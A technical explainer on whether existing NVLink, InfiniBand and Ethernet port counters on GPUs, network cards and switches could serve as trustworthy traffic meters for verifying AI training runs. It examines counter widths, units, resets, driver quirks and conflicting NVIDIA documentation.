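# Existing NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet port counters as traffic meters for AI chips

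## Interconnects, port counters and what a trustworthy meter needs

A port counter is a running count of the bytes, packets or errors that pass through one port, the point where a cable or a chip-to-chip link meets a piece of hardware. Ports commonly keep such counters on the chips that train and run AI models, and on the network cards and switches around them. Operators, the companies or governments that run the hardware, read these counters to find faulty cables and overloaded links. Some researchers in AI governance would also use them to check what an operator says about the training runs on its machines.

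### Two layers of network

Developers train most large AI models on GPUs, processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. A single GPU has far too little memory and speed for a large model, so operators connect thousands of them in two layers. Within a server or rack, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, connects its GPUs by NVLink, a high-speed link that runs either directly between GPUs or through switch chips. In NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVLink switches connect each of the 72 GPUs to every other. Between racks, network cards send traffic over InfiniBand, a network standard common in supercomputers and AI clusters, or over Ethernet, the standard in ordinary data centres. Both can carry RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card moves data directly into another machine's memory. The Ethernet version is called RoCE.

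The inner layer is much faster. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU in that rack, and 0.45 terabytes per second for the network. Both figures include sending and receiving, so the combined count of outgoing bytes on one GPU's NVLink ports could rise by about 1.5 terabytes per second.

Training fills these links because the GPUs must keep their copies of the model identical. In a common arrangement, each group of GPUs works through its own share of the training examples and computes a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. The groups then average their gradients before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the gradient is 200 gigabytes at every step. A finished model that answers questions exchanges far less data with the outside, since text enters and leaves as tokens, word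 fragments that take a few bytes each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this difference to propose sets of, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside connection wide enough for tokens but too narrow for gradients. A verifier, someone who wants to check the operator's claims without having to trust the operator, could then use a meter on the outside ports to see whether the limit holds. Rules that depend on the size of a training run create the demand for such checks. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures.

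Training and answering questions differ less in their traffic inside the rack than outside it. NVIDIA sells NVLink for both, partly because many current models route each token to a few specialised sub-networks ("experts") that may sit on different GPUs. Heavy NVLink traffic alone therefore doesn't show that a model is being trained.

### From register to dashboard

A reading starts in a register, a small memory in the port's circuitry that the hardware increments as data passes. People monitoring the port see the register's value only through software, which on an NVIDIA GPU has several layers.

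The lowest layer is firmware, software that runs on the device itself. The next is the driver, the operating system's software for controlling the GPU. Some GPUs have a small management processor, the GSP, which can take over management tasks that the driver used to perform on the server's main processor, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, as files stored on the server's disk. NVML, NVIDIA's library for reading and managing GPUs, sits above the driver, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi is built on it. DCGM, the Data Center GPU Manager, uses the driver and NVML to gather readings across a server, and an add-on, the DCGM Exporter, passes them to the cluster's monitoring system.

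A "current" value from DCGM can also be out of date. A monitoring program asks DCGM's background process, the host engine, to collect particular quantities from particular devices at a set interval. According to NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches*, each sample contains a device, a value, a status and a timestamp for when DCGM collected the value. A program that later asks for the latest value normally gets the stored sample, without a new query to the hardware. With collection every 30 seconds, that sample can be half a minute old. Samples are held in the server's memory, where newer ones replace older ones, and they are lost when the host engine stops unless someone has exported them. Gaps are also hard to interpret, because the command-line display shows N/A whether a field is unsupported, a permission is missing or the first sample has not yet arrived.

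Network cards and switches have their own firmware, drivers and tools, but the chain is much the same. All of it runs on the operator's equipment, and the operator has administrator rights over most of the software. DCGM can feed synthetic values into its fields so that engineers can test their alarms. NVIDIA's *Learn* describes this feature as intended for isolated test environments. An operator could therefore easily produce a file of plausible readings without any traffic.

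### Cumulative counts, wraps and resets

Most counters in this field are cumulative: they add up everything since a command or restart last reset them to zero. A program calculates the average rate over an interval by subtracting the earlier reading from the later one and dividing by the time between them. *Counter32*, in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces the internet standard's definition of a 32-bit counter, under which counters have no defined starting value and a single value generally carries no information. NVIDIA similarly advises DCGM users to take a baseline before the interval of interest and subtract it afterwards.

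Subtracting one reading from the next works until the counter reaches its maximum, which is 4,294,967,295 for a 32-bit counter. The counter then either wraps, starting again from zero, or saturates, staying at the maximum. The usual correction for wrapping, described by GÉANT, which runs Europe's research and education network, is to assume exactly one wrap when the second reading is lower than the first and add 2<sup>32</sup> to the difference.

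Suppose a program reads a byte counter at 4,294,000,000, then reads it again ten seconds later. Here are four things that could have happened in between.

| Event in the ten seconds | Second reading | Bytes the program computes | Bytes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrap | 1,032,704 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Two wraps | 1,032,704 | 2,000,000 | 4,296,967,296 |
| Reset after 500,000 bytes, then 1,032,704 more | 1,032,704 | 2,000,000 | 1,532,704 |
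| Saturation | 4,294,967,295 | 967,295 | 2,000,000 |

Three different histories produce the same second reading. The program counts the traffic correctly in one, misses more than 99.9% of it in another, and adds almost half a million bytes that never crossed the port in the third. Two wraps in ten seconds would need only about 430 megabytes per second, a small fraction of what a port in an AI cluster carries, so the width of a counter and the interval between readings matter a great deal. A reset can also leave no trace in the readings. If the first reading had been low, say 1,000, the counter could have gone back to zero and climbed past 1,000 again before the second, and the subtraction would have looked normal. Saturation is easier to detect, because a value stuck at the maximum shows that the true figure is at least that high.

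### Diagnostic counters and meters

These weaknesses are tolerable for the counters' original purpose, which is diagnosis. NVIDIA's *About* page for DCGM lists the intended users as data-centre administrators, developers of monitoring software, equipment makers, and support engineers investigating failures. All of them want accurate readings, and they trust the operator, and often are the operator. Easy resets are convenient for them because, for example, an administrator who has replaced a cable can zero an error counter to see whether new errors appear. That administrator would gain nothing from a false reading.

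A meter has to work for a reader who doesn't trust its operator. Electricity companies seal their meters because they bill from devices inside customers' houses. Features that help an engineer become loopholes when the reader's and operator's interests diverge. NVIDIA's *NvLink Methods*, for example, documents a function that freezes the receive and transmit counters of an NVLink link. An engineer can use it to hold the count at the end of a test, but an operator could also use it at the start of a training run to hide the run's traffic.

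O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They write that AI chips already count operations and data movement for debugging, but that the user can directly control and reset those counts. A "secure meter" would have to keep its values out of the user's control and allow resets only on agreed occasions, such as a licence renewal. Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering and judges reusing existing counters to be the cheapest, because the silicon is already there. He also judges it the weakest against a hostile operator, because the counters can be reached through firmware interfaces. He would reserve it for domestic regulation where the providers cooperate. That is reasonable, though a provider that cooperates fully has little need for a meter. Scher and Thiergart consider a much harder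 case, in which a well-resourced state tries to break an agreement undetected.

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could afford to alter it, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice that somebody has. Ansari argues for the tamper-evident standard, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear agreements. This standard is also more practical for traffic counts, because chips and network parts in a large cluster fail regularly and operators replace or restart them. A ban on resets would become unworkable within days, but ordinary maintenance could continue if every reset had to leave a trace.

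### Six requirements for a meter

For traffic counts, a tamper-evident meter has to meet six requirements.

1. Coverage of all relevant traffic. Bytes that take a path without a counter are missing from the total, however exact the counters on the other paths.
2. Defined units. If a counter adds one for every four bytes and the verifier takes it for a byte count, the total comes out at a quarter of the truth.
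3. No lost counts. The counter must be wide enough, and the readings frequent enough, that a double wrap like the one in the table cannot happen unnoticed.
4. No unrecorded reset. A restart at three in the morning may set the counter to zero, provided that the verifier learns of the restart and of the last value before it.
5. Authenticated and fresh readings. Without proof of origin and time, an operator could send in Sunday's quiet figures again on Monday.
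6. Binding to an identified chip and port. "GPU 0" exists in every server, so an unbound reading from an idle machine could stand in for one from a busy machine.

Full coverage depends on the whole installation and can't come from any single chip. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* sets out the reference design for the company's previous rack generation, in which each of the rack's 18 compute trays has four network cards for traffic between GPUs, a separate BlueField card with its own fast ports, and slow ports for management. A verifier who adds up traffic through only the four main cards misses whatever leaves through the BlueField card. O'Gara and colleagues note that data inside the server can also bypass NVLink by travelling, more slowly, over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a GPU and the main processor, and on from there to other GPUs. No single network card or switch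 can provide a full record, because each receives information only about the devices directly attached to it.

A verifier with sound readings from 99% of the ports could still miss a link that joins two permitted clusters into a forbidden one. Each cluster can average its gradients internally and exchange only the averages with the other, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could serve as the bridge.

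Byte counts are harder to interpret when the network itself processes data. NVIDIA's NVLink switches can sum data from several GPUs in transit and copy one message to many receivers. The number of bytes entering such a switch may therefore differ from the number leaving it, even if every counter is correct, so the verifier has to know the port and direction of each count.

To handle resets, O'Gara and colleagues look to monotonic counters, whose value can only increase and is kept when power is lost. The value would probably be stored in flash memory, which writes slowly and wears out, so a chip cannot save every increment in a traffic count. They suggest copying the value to flash at intervals, perhaps once an hour, and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. The designer also has to allow for an operator who deliberately cuts the power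 at the worst possible moment.

A cryptographic signature would authenticate each reading. The device creates a pair of keys and signs readings with the private key, which stays in the device. The verifier records the public key in advance, and anyone who has it can confirm which device signed. To rule out an old reading, the verifier can send a random number and require the device to sign it together with the count. The same kind of key can sign an attestation, a statement of the device's identity, firmware and configuration, but it need not include a traffic count.

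A signature also covers only what reaches the signing circuit. O'Gara and colleagues note that, in general, a secure cryptographic module's output is not trustworthy if its input is corrupt, even when the module processes that input correctly. If the count passes through the driver and a library before a protected module signs it, the operator can change the number on the way, and the signature will still be valid. The path from the register to the signing circuit therefore needs as much protection as the key. The key needs physical protection, since an operator who copies it out of the chip can sign any figure for any port at any time.

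## InfiniBand specifications: what the port counters record and when they stop

The InfiniBand Trade Association defines InfiniBand's port counters in a standard, so a counter should mean the same thing on any vendor's equipment. But drivers and monitoring tools depart from the standard, in some cases changing a reading by a factor of four or leaving a busy port's count stuck at one number.

### How a query reaches a port

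InfiniBand devices answer requests for counter values through a performance management agent. *Definitions of Managed Objects for the InfiniBand Performance Management Agent (PMA)* (Harnedy, 2004), a draft internet standard based on version 1.1 of the InfiniBand specification, lists the agent as mandatory on all nodes. O'Reilly's *Required Features*, from a book on the InfiniBand architecture, exempts only repeaters. The basic counters always run, according to O'Reilly's *Mandatory Performance Attributes*, so nobody has to switch them on before a training run.

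A program reads the counters by sending the agent a management datagram, a small packet in a fixed format. The header gives the management class (performance), the method (Get to read, Set to write) and the attribute, which identifies the block of values to read or write. In the Linux kernel's definitions, attribute 0x0012 is the basic set, PortCounters, and attribute 0x001D is a newer 64-bit set, PortCountersExtended. A byte called PortSelect holds the port number. The agent replies with the values filled in.

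The usual Linux tool for reading these counters is perfquery. It takes a device's network address and a port number (`perfquery 32 1` reads port 1 of the device at address 32), so an administrator can read the counters on a switch, or on the card in another server, without logging in to it.

The agent can be software that the operator is able to replace. Mellanox, the InfiniBand manufacturer that NVIDIA bought in 2020, wrote the Linux driver for its mlx5 family of network cards. On cards with the necessary support, a routine in the driver handles performance Gets on the server's main processor. It reads the card's registers, does some arithmetic and writes the result into the reply. Batheesh's *IB/mlx5* corrected a version that accidentally wrote the received total into the transmit field.

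### The two sets of counters

These are the widths in the kernel's definitions. Unicast packets have one recipient, and multicast packets are ones that the network copies to several.

| Quantity | PortCounters | PortCountersExtended |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent; data received | 32 bits each | 64 bits each |
| Packets sent; packets received | 32 bits each | 64 bits each |
| Unicast packets sent; received | – | 64 bits each |
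| Multicast packets sent; received | – | 64 bits each |
| Time spent waiting to send | 32 bits | – |
| Symbol errors, receive errors, discarded packets and similar | 16 bits each | – |
| Link recoveries, link failures, packets blocked by filters | 8 bits each | – |
| Link integrity errors; buffer overruns | 4 bits each | – |

Harnedy gives the traffic fields in PortCounters a maximum of 65,535, as if they were 16 bits wide, but the kernel and the drivers use 32 bits. He also divides the basic set into mandatory error counters and optional traffic counters, which read zero on a device that doesn't implement them. Putting error counters first makes sense for an engineer looking for a bad cable, but a verifier would put traffic counters first.

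The unicast and multicast fields count only packets. Mellanox's cards keep separate byte counts for the two kinds of traffic, but the driver adds them together before it reports the data total. A verifier who wants to allow for multicast copies therefore has to estimate their size from the packet counts.

The PortXmitWait field counts clock ticks in which the port had data to send but sent none, because the receiver had no room or other traffic had priority. It helps distinguish an idle port from a blocked one when the traffic total is low.

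### Which bytes the data counters include

Both sets count data in units of four bytes. Harnedy defines the transmit counter as the number of bytes sent on all of the port's virtual lanes, divided by four, and defines the receive counter the same way for data received. Virtual lanes are separate queues that share one physical link.

A packet begins with a start delimiter and ends with a checksum called the VCRC, followed by an end delimiter. The counter includes everything between the start delimiter and the VCRC, which is the headers, the payload and an inner checksum. It excludes link packets, the short messages that neighbouring ports exchange to report their available buffer space.

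Suppose a packet carries 4,096 bytes of payload, 20 bytes of headers and a 4-byte inner checksum. The counter rises by 1,030. Multiplying by four gives 4,120 bytes, about 0.6% more than the payload. With only 256 bytes of payload and the same overhead, the excess would be more than 9%. The packet counter allows a rough correction because each packet adds one set of headers to the total.

Under the standard, the data counters "may" include packets with errors, so two compliant devices could report slightly different totals for the same cable. A packet that the sender retransmits is counted twice because it crosses the port twice. When a received packet exceeds the maximum length, the counter may include the excess, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Port Counters and Events*.

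The documentation is a worse source of error than the definition. That NVIDIA page, part of the manual for the company's network management software, labels both data counters "in bytes" but then defines them as octets divided by four. Its entry for received data also lists the packet's contents as "excluded", which is presumably a mistake because it would leave nothing to count.

The Linux kernel's *sysfs interface common for all infiniband devices* explains the divisor of four as "lanes", the parallel channels that make up a link. Many InfiniBand links have four lanes, but the mlx5 driver divides by four regardless of the link's width, and ManKier's *perfquery*, a copy of the tool's manual, describes the unit simply as octets divided by four. Someone who multiplied the counter reading by the number of lanes would get half the true figure on a two-lane link.

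In NVIDIA's *high frequency primary telemetry fields*, PortXmitDataExtended is the number of bytes that passed during the sample period, whereas the usual counter of that name is a cumulative total in units of four bytes. Multiplying the reading by four would overstate the traffic fourfold, and subtracting one reading from the next would give only the change in the rate.

### What happens when a counter is full

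The 32-bit counters saturate, which Harnedy describes as stopping at "all 1's" (the maximum) until a reset. For data, the maximum is about 17.2 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the 200-gigabyte gradient in the earlier example. The error counters are much smaller, and the 4-bit ones stop at 15.

A saturating counter doesn't record traffic after it reaches its maximum, but it makes resets easier to detect. Its value never falls by itself, so a reading lower than the previous one must come from a reset or a false report. With a wrapping counter, a lower reading could also mean that the counter passed its maximum and started again from zero.

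That inference depends on the driver following the standard, and drivers have not always done so. On Ethernet (RoCE) ports, the driver for an older family of Mellanox cards filled the 32-bit fields with only the lowest 32 bits of the card's own 64-bit counts, so the reported values wrapped. Dibbiny (2015), in *IB/mlx4*, changed the driver to report the maximum instead of wrapping, as the InfiniBand specification requires.

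Nine months later, Lameter (2015), in *IB 64 bit counter support*, still described 32-bit byte counters that wrapped several times a minute, whereas Red Hat's *InfiniBand performance counter stops counting at 4.3 billion* describes counters that stop instead. A verifier therefore needs the driver version as well as the counter reading.

The evidence is less direct for the 64-bit counters. O'Reilly's *Optional PM Attributes* states a general rule that optional event counters start at zero after a reset and stop at their maximum value, all ones. PortCountersExtended is optional, so its fields should stop at 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 under that rule, but the paper does not mention the 64-bit counters where it states the rule.

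For the data fields, the mlx5 driver instead adds two 64-bit byte counts from the card, one for unicast and one for multicast, and divides the sum by four by shifting it right by two bits. Mellanox's code has no overflow check like Dibbiny's. The largest value it can report is therefore 2<sup>62</sup> − 1, so a program waiting for all ones would never see that value.

The addition can also overflow. If the card's unicast count had saturated at 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 and its multicast count was 101 bytes, the 64-bit sum would wrap to 100, and the driver would report 25. A correctly saturating register would then look as if it had wrapped. If the register wraps, the reported value wraps with it. The driver source doesn't show whether the card's register saturates or wraps.

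None of this is likely to matter for honest traffic, because a single port would have to send continuously for years to reach 2<sup>64</sup> bytes, or about 18 exabytes. With the 64-bit counters, resets are a much bigger concern for a verifier than overflow.

### Where Linux shows each set

Linux presents the counters as read-only files. Each device under `/sys/class/infiniband/` has a folder for every port, and each port's `counters` folder contains files such as `port_xmit_data` and `port_rcv_packets`. When someone reads one of these files, the kernel makes the same kind of Get request that perfquery sends and returns one field from the reply.

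At first the files showed the 32-bit traffic counters. Lameter proposed replacing these with the extended, 64-bit counters, but other developers pointed out that not every device could supply them. Jason Gunthorpe repeatedly found systems that answered the extended query but had several fields fixed at zero, and Doug Ledford got an error when he tried the query on an old Mellanox card. The kernel's developers adopted a version by Lameter, in *IB/core*, that uses the 64-bit counters where a device reports support for them and the 32-bit counters elsewhere.

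The main filenames are the same in both cases, so `port_xmit_data` can be a 64-bit count on one server and a 32-bit count on the next. The Linux kernel's documentation describes only the 64-bit version. A file called `unicast_xmit_packets` is a good sign that the extended set is in use, since the basic set has no such field. A server without that file may still have 64-bit counters, because some devices support 64-bit totals without the unicast and multicast counts.

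Some installations kept the two sets of counters in separate folders. A server listing posted to the Beowulf mailing list, in *Any pointers to the what the fields in the sysfs for infiniband*, shows a second folder, `counters_ext`, containing files such as `port_rcv_data_64`. A monitoring script written for one arrangement could fail on the other, or read the smaller counter without giving an error.

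perfquery still reads the basic set unless its user adds the option `-x`, according to the manual. On a port that has been busy for a while, the default output can sit at 4,294,967,295 while the 64-bit counter carries on normally. With the mlx5 driver the default is less useful still, because the routine that answers basic queries fills in the error fields and leaves out the traffic fields entirely. NVIDIA's *Networking IBUtils2 Utility Documentation* describes a different tool, ibdiagnet, which collects both sets by default.

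In all of these tools, a zero can mean either that no traffic passed or that the device never implemented the counter. The standard also has a separate sampling feature, which counts chosen events over a set interval. Yang and Tsang (2001), in *Infiniband Performance Management MIB*, note that if the requested port doesn't exist, this feature's timers still run normally and its counts come back as zero. In the kernel discussion, Hal Rosenstock suggested omitting the files for unsupported counters so that a reader could distinguish a missing counter from a real zero.

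### One total per port

Neither set of counters identifies the job, process or destination behind the traffic. If a network card carries both gradients for a training run and traffic for a chatbot's users, its transmit counter records only their total. To assign the bytes to a job, a verifier needs other records, such as the operator's schedule of which job ran on which server, and those come from the party under inspection.

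Totals can also cover more or less than one port's traffic. Setting PortSelect to 255 requests the sum over all of a device's ports. If the device can't provide that sum, perfquery can read each port and add the results.

The mlx5 driver normally takes its error counts from the physical port, but its traffic totals from the counters of a virtual port, the share of a card that one copy of the driver controls. If an operator has divided a card among several virtual machines, one machine's total may therefore cover only part of the traffic that went through the cable. The driver can also read some newer ports one plane at a time, where a plane is one of several parallel parts of the port, so the verifier has to know whether a figure covers one plane or all of them.

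InfiniBand counters can partly separate traffic by type. A sender marks each packet with a service level, a number from 0 to 15, which the network uses to choose a virtual lane. Optional counters record data sent and received per service level. Others count packets and data per virtual lane and per operation code, which identifies the kind of transfer. ManKier lists perfquery options for all of these. ibdiagnet collects the service-level and lane counters only if the user requests them and the device supports them.

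The mlx5 driver's routine for Gets handles requests for the extended set and for the device's capabilities separately, and it treats any other attribute as a request for the basic set. A program that asked for data per service level this way would receive a reply laid out as PortCounters instead.

Even with full support, the operator chooses the service levels. A training job with its own level would be easy to identify, but an operator who wanted to hide the job could assign it the level that the verifier associates with storage traffic.

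### What switch ports add

Switches also have agents, and on a switch PortSelect identifies one of the ports that the cables plug into. A cable between a server and a switch therefore has a counter at each end. The switch's readings don't pass through the server's driver, so an operator who has altered that driver would have to alter the switch's readings too.

Switch ports also count packets that the switch did not forward. Relay errors are packets that had no usable route, or whose route led back out of the port they arrived on. Transmit discards include packets that stayed too long in the switch or at the front of a queue. These losses, like multicast, can make a switch's total input differ from its total output, as also happens with NVLink switches.

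Constraint errors may be more interesting. InfiniBand operators can divide a network into partitions, groups of devices that may communicate only with one another, and a switch that enforces them counts the packets it blocks as constraint errors. If two clusters were supposed to stay separate, a rise in this counter could mean that one had tried to reach the other. But the counter also includes packets blocked for unrelated reasons, such as an unexpected protocol version. It is 8 bits wide, so it stops at 255, and it doesn't record which devices sent the packets.

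## NVLink documentation: what the GPU and switch counters record

NVLink belongs to NVIDIA, and the public definitions of its counters are the descriptions in NVIDIA's software manuals, often one line each. An outsider therefore can't compare a driver with a standard shared by many manufacturers, as they can with InfiniBand. The manuals describe several ways to read the same traffic, in different units, and NVIDIA's descriptions conflict on whether one set of readings includes packet headers.

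### The programmable counters on early GPUs

NVML's first interface for NVLink traffic covered GPUs from the Pascal generation of 2016 onwards. It gave each link two utilization counters, numbered 0 and 1, each with a transmit count and a receive count. A program had to set each counter to measure cycles, packets or bytes, either for all traffic or only for certain kinds, such as reads. NVIDIA recommended doing this before reading a counter, because the counters had no default state. A reading of 5,000,000 could mean five megabytes or five million packets, depending on the setting.

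Every program on the server shared these settings. DCGM programmed the counters when it began monitoring, but it couldn't stop another tool from changing them afterwards. NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* give the profiler nvprof as an example and warn that DCGM might then return errors or invalid values. NVIDIA's remedy was a pair of nvidia-smi commands that set both counters back to counting bytes for all traffic. A DCGM sample doesn't include the counter's setting, so someone reading an old log could easily miss the change.

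NVIDIA has since deprecated this interface, including the functions that froze, reset and reconfigured the counters. Some users had found it confusing. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Got a message "Failed to get throughput counters"*, the owner of an A100, a 2020 GPU, asked how to choose the counter number after the command-line tool failed to return any throughput readings.

NVML's list of readable fields still has "bandwidth" values for counter sets 0 and 1, with one value for each of twelve links and a total for each set. NVIDIA's *Field Value Enums* gives no unit for them, presumably because the unit depended on the setting. The descriptions also use "lane" for a whole link.

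### Throughput in KiB

NVIDIA now directs programmers to four throughput fields instead. DATA_TX and DATA_RX count the data a link sends and receives, while RAW_TX and RAW_RX also include protocol overhead. All four count in KiB (1,024 bytes). A program specifies a link by its number, or passes the largest possible number to get the sum over all the GPU's links.

These fields suit a verifier better, because their unit is fixed and nobody has to configure them. Subtracting DATA from RAW also gives the overhead. The ratio of overhead to data is higher when packets are small, so it is a rough guide to packet size. It is still easy to mistake KiB for kilobytes, which would understate the traffic by about 2%.

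Despite the name "throughput", these fields are almost certainly cumulative, because NVIDIA calls them counters and gives their unit as KiB, not KiB per second. NVIDIA doesn't state when the count starts. The same list defines a GPU's energy consumption as the total since the driver was last reloaded, and the NVLink counts may well start then too.

The list also doesn't show which GPU generations support the throughput fields. The old interface covered Pascal and newer GPUs, but its replacement may not support all of them.

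### Packet and byte totals for NVLink 5

The fifth generation of NVLink, introduced with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, added counters for the total packets and bytes that each link sends and receives. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the catalogue of DCGM fields, lists matching fields numbered 1200 to 1203. These fields give totals across all of a GPU's links and work only on NVLink 5 and later. Dividing the bytes by the packets gives the average packet size.

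The error counts that came with these totals closely resemble InfiniBand's. They include link integrity errors, buffer overruns and a now deprecated count of packets dropped on "VL15", the virtual lane that InfiniBand reserves for management traffic. DCGM also has an NVLink field for the time a port spends waiting to send, which NVIDIA describes as an "InfiniBand Port Counter". NVIDIA seems to have reused part of the counter design it acquired with Mellanox.

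The word "bytes" is therefore worth checking. NVIDIA's manual for its network management software also labels InfiniBand's data counters "in bytes", even though each unit stands for four bytes. The description of the NVLink 5 totals doesn't suggest a division by four, and the software may already correct for one. But a fourfold error would be serious, and an engineer could rule it out by sending a known amount of data and reading the counter before and after.

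NVIDIA also doesn't specify whether the NVLink 5 byte totals include headers or data resent after an error. Separate fields count the blocks that the link's retransmission mechanism sends and the blocks it retries. If 1% of the blocks were retries, including them would change the byte total by roughly 1%.

### Rates from GPM and DCGM

NVML's GPU performance metrics (GPM) are available on Hopper (the generation before Blackwell) and newer GPUs. A program takes two samples, and NVML calculates averages over the time between them. For NVLink, the results are transmit and receive rates in MiB (1,048,576 bytes) per second, for each link and for the whole GPU.

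NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* also lists cumulative counts of the bytes read and written on each link "since reboot". On paper, these are the NVLink readings closest to a meter, because the description specifies the unit, direction, link and starting point. However, it doesn't specify what has to reboot. An administrator can reset a GPU or reload its driver without restarting the server, and it is unclear from the description whether either action would reset the count. The description also doesn't specify whether the bytes include headers. There is no total for all links, so a program has to read each link and add the counts.

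DCGM has its own profiling fields for bytes sent (1011) and bytes received (1012). According to NVIDIA's user guide, *Feature Overview*, they are average rates in bytes per second. DCGM calculates them once per second by default and at most ten times per second. If a link carries one gigabyte in a one-second interval, the reading is 1 GB/s whether the data came steadily or in a burst.

To get a total from these rates, a program multiplies each rate by the length of its interval and adds the results. The total omits any interval without a saved reading. Suppose DCGM calculates a rate every second, but the monitoring system saves only the latest value every 30 seconds. The saved values cover one second in thirty, and a five-second gradient exchange could fall entirely between two of them. A cumulative counter read every 30 seconds would include the whole exchange.

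Some zeros are also misleading. A GPU can't always measure every profiling quantity at once, so DCGM alternates between groups of them, which NVIDIA calls multiplexing. If a program asks for values too often while DCGM is alternating, some come back as zero. In NVIDIA's example list of groups, the two NVLink fields are in their own group, which DCGM can collect alongside the others. The list is from a T4, which has no NVLink ports, so a field's appearance in such a list doesn't prove that the hardware supports it.

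The following example, which ignores headers and retransmissions, shows how each interface would report a GPU sending 200 gigabytes over NVLink at a steady rate in ten seconds.

| Interface | GPUs | Unit | Transmit reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML utilization counters | Pascal onwards; now deprecated | Chosen by the user | Depends on the setting |
| NVML throughput fields | Not stated | KiB | Rises by 195,312,500 |
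| NVLink 5 byte totals | Blackwell onwards | Bytes | Rise by 200,000,000,000 |
| GPM rates | Hopper onwards | MiB per second | About 19,073 |
| GPM byte counts | Not stated | Bytes since reboot | Rise by 200,000,000,000, summed over the links |
| DCGM profiling fields | Includes Volta, the generation after Pascal | Bytes per second | About 20,000,000,000 |

### Headers in the profiling fields

NVIDIA gives contradictory definitions of whether fields 1011 and 1012 include protocol headers. It defines them in the catalogue as bytes "including both header and payload", but in the user guide as a rate "not including protocol headers". A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* matches the catalogue, but the wording is nearly identical, so it is probably a copy and adds little evidence.

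The user guide seems more deliberate, because its entry for NVLink excludes headers while the next entry, for PCIe, includes them. The catalogue uses the same phrase for both, and someone may have copied it from one to the other. But the catalogue mentions Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, whereas the user guide's NVLink entry still gives the speed of second-generation NVLink as its example. The definition could have changed in between.

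An engineer could settle this for a particular GPU and software version by running a steady transfer and comparing the DCGM rate with the DATA and RAW throughput fields. The difference matters most for traffic sent in small packets.

### Cumulative fields and rates in DCGM

The catalogue is also unclear about which fields accumulate. It defines field 1011 as a "total number of bytes", which sounds cumulative, but the user guide describes a rate. The sample configuration supports the user guide by classing the field as a gauge, a value that can go down as well as up. Someone who relied on the catalogue alone might subtract each reading from the next and mistake a steady 20 gigabytes per second for almost no traffic.

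| DCGM fields | Quantity | Cumulative or rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1200–1203 | Packets and bytes over all links, NVLink 5 and later | Cumulative |
| 1011–1012 | Bytes sent and received by the whole GPU | Rate, according to the user guide |
| 1040–1075 | Bytes sent and received on each of links 0–17 | Probably a rate, like 1011–1012 |
| 1532–1533 | Bytes sent and received on any chosen link | Unclear |
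| 440–449, 475–480, 494–496, 825–843, 879–897, 1529–1531 | "Throughput" per link or over all links | Unclear; no unit |
| 780–781, 861–862 | "Throughput" of NVSwitch ports and whole switches | Unclear; no unit |

Fields 1532 and 1533 are the hardest to classify. NVIDIA calls them "GPM counters" and explains that DCGM passes the link number to the corresponding GPM metric. But GPM has both a rate in MiB per second and a cumulative byte count for each link, and it is unclear from the description which one DCGM requests.

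"TOTAL" in a field's name isn't a reliable guide either. It means a running sum over time in the name of field 1201 (bytes sent over NVLink 5), but a sum over all links in the name of field 843 (transmit throughput). For PCIe, by contrast, NVIDIA provides separate fields for the rate and the total, and describes the total as a cumulative counter in bytes.

### Links that the fields leave out

DCGM's older per-link fields have the link number in their names and cover only links 0 to 17, but a Rubin GPU has 36 links. A script that adds up these fields would include at most half of a Rubin GPU's links, and it might run without any error. Newer fields, such as 1529 to 1533, take the link number as a separate input, so NVIDIA can support GPUs with more links without adding field names. GPM's list already has room for 72 links.

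The fields that sum over the whole GPU avoid this problem, but they don't break traffic down by link. Where NVLink connects GPUs directly, a per-link count shows how much data went to each neighbour, because NVML can identify the device at the other end of a link. In a rack where every link goes to a switch, the GPU's counts show which link the data left through but not which GPU received it.

NVIDIA's chip-to-chip connection, C2C, links a GPU to an NVIDIA CPU in the same module. DCGM counts C2C traffic in separate fields from NVLink traffic, so a verifier who looked only at the NVLink fields could miss data that moved from a GPU to the CPU, and from there possibly to a network card. One pair of C2C fields counts sent and received traffic including headers, and another pair counts only the data.

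### What the NVSwitch counters add

NVSwitch chips also have traffic counters. NVIDIA says DCGM has been able to read telemetry from these chips since version 3.1.3. The catalogue lists transmit and receive throughput for each port and for each switch as a whole. It gives no units, and it describes the per-port fields as covering ports 0 to 17, although NVIDIA's later switch chips have more ports.

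Other DCGM fields identify the device and link at the far end of each switch port, so a verifier could pair each GPU link with its switch port and compare the GPU's transmit count with the port's receive count. A mismatch would mean that a reading was wrong or that the counters were measuring different things. But the switch's reading has no documented unit, so the verifier would first have to work out how the two numbers should relate. Where DCGM supplies both readings, both pass through software on the same server, so an operator who had altered DCGM could make them agree.

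The public documentation is thinner for NVLink 5 switches. In NVIDIA's current racks, these switches sit in trays separate from the servers, and NVIDIA's NVLink management software collects their readings through a component called NMX-T. The manual's page on NMX-T's metrics, *Counters*, lists none and refers readers to document 1092300 on NVOnline, NVIDIA's portal for partners. An outsider can't learn from that page whether the switches in a Blackwell rack count bytes, or over what period.

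UFM Telemetry is part of NVIDIA's network management software. In its manual, *NVLink Info* lists field names for multicast traffic and for reductions, in which a switch combines data from several GPUs. These fields count packets and data at each port for incoming read and write requests, incoming responses, and responses that the switch itself generates. Other fields count dropped packets.

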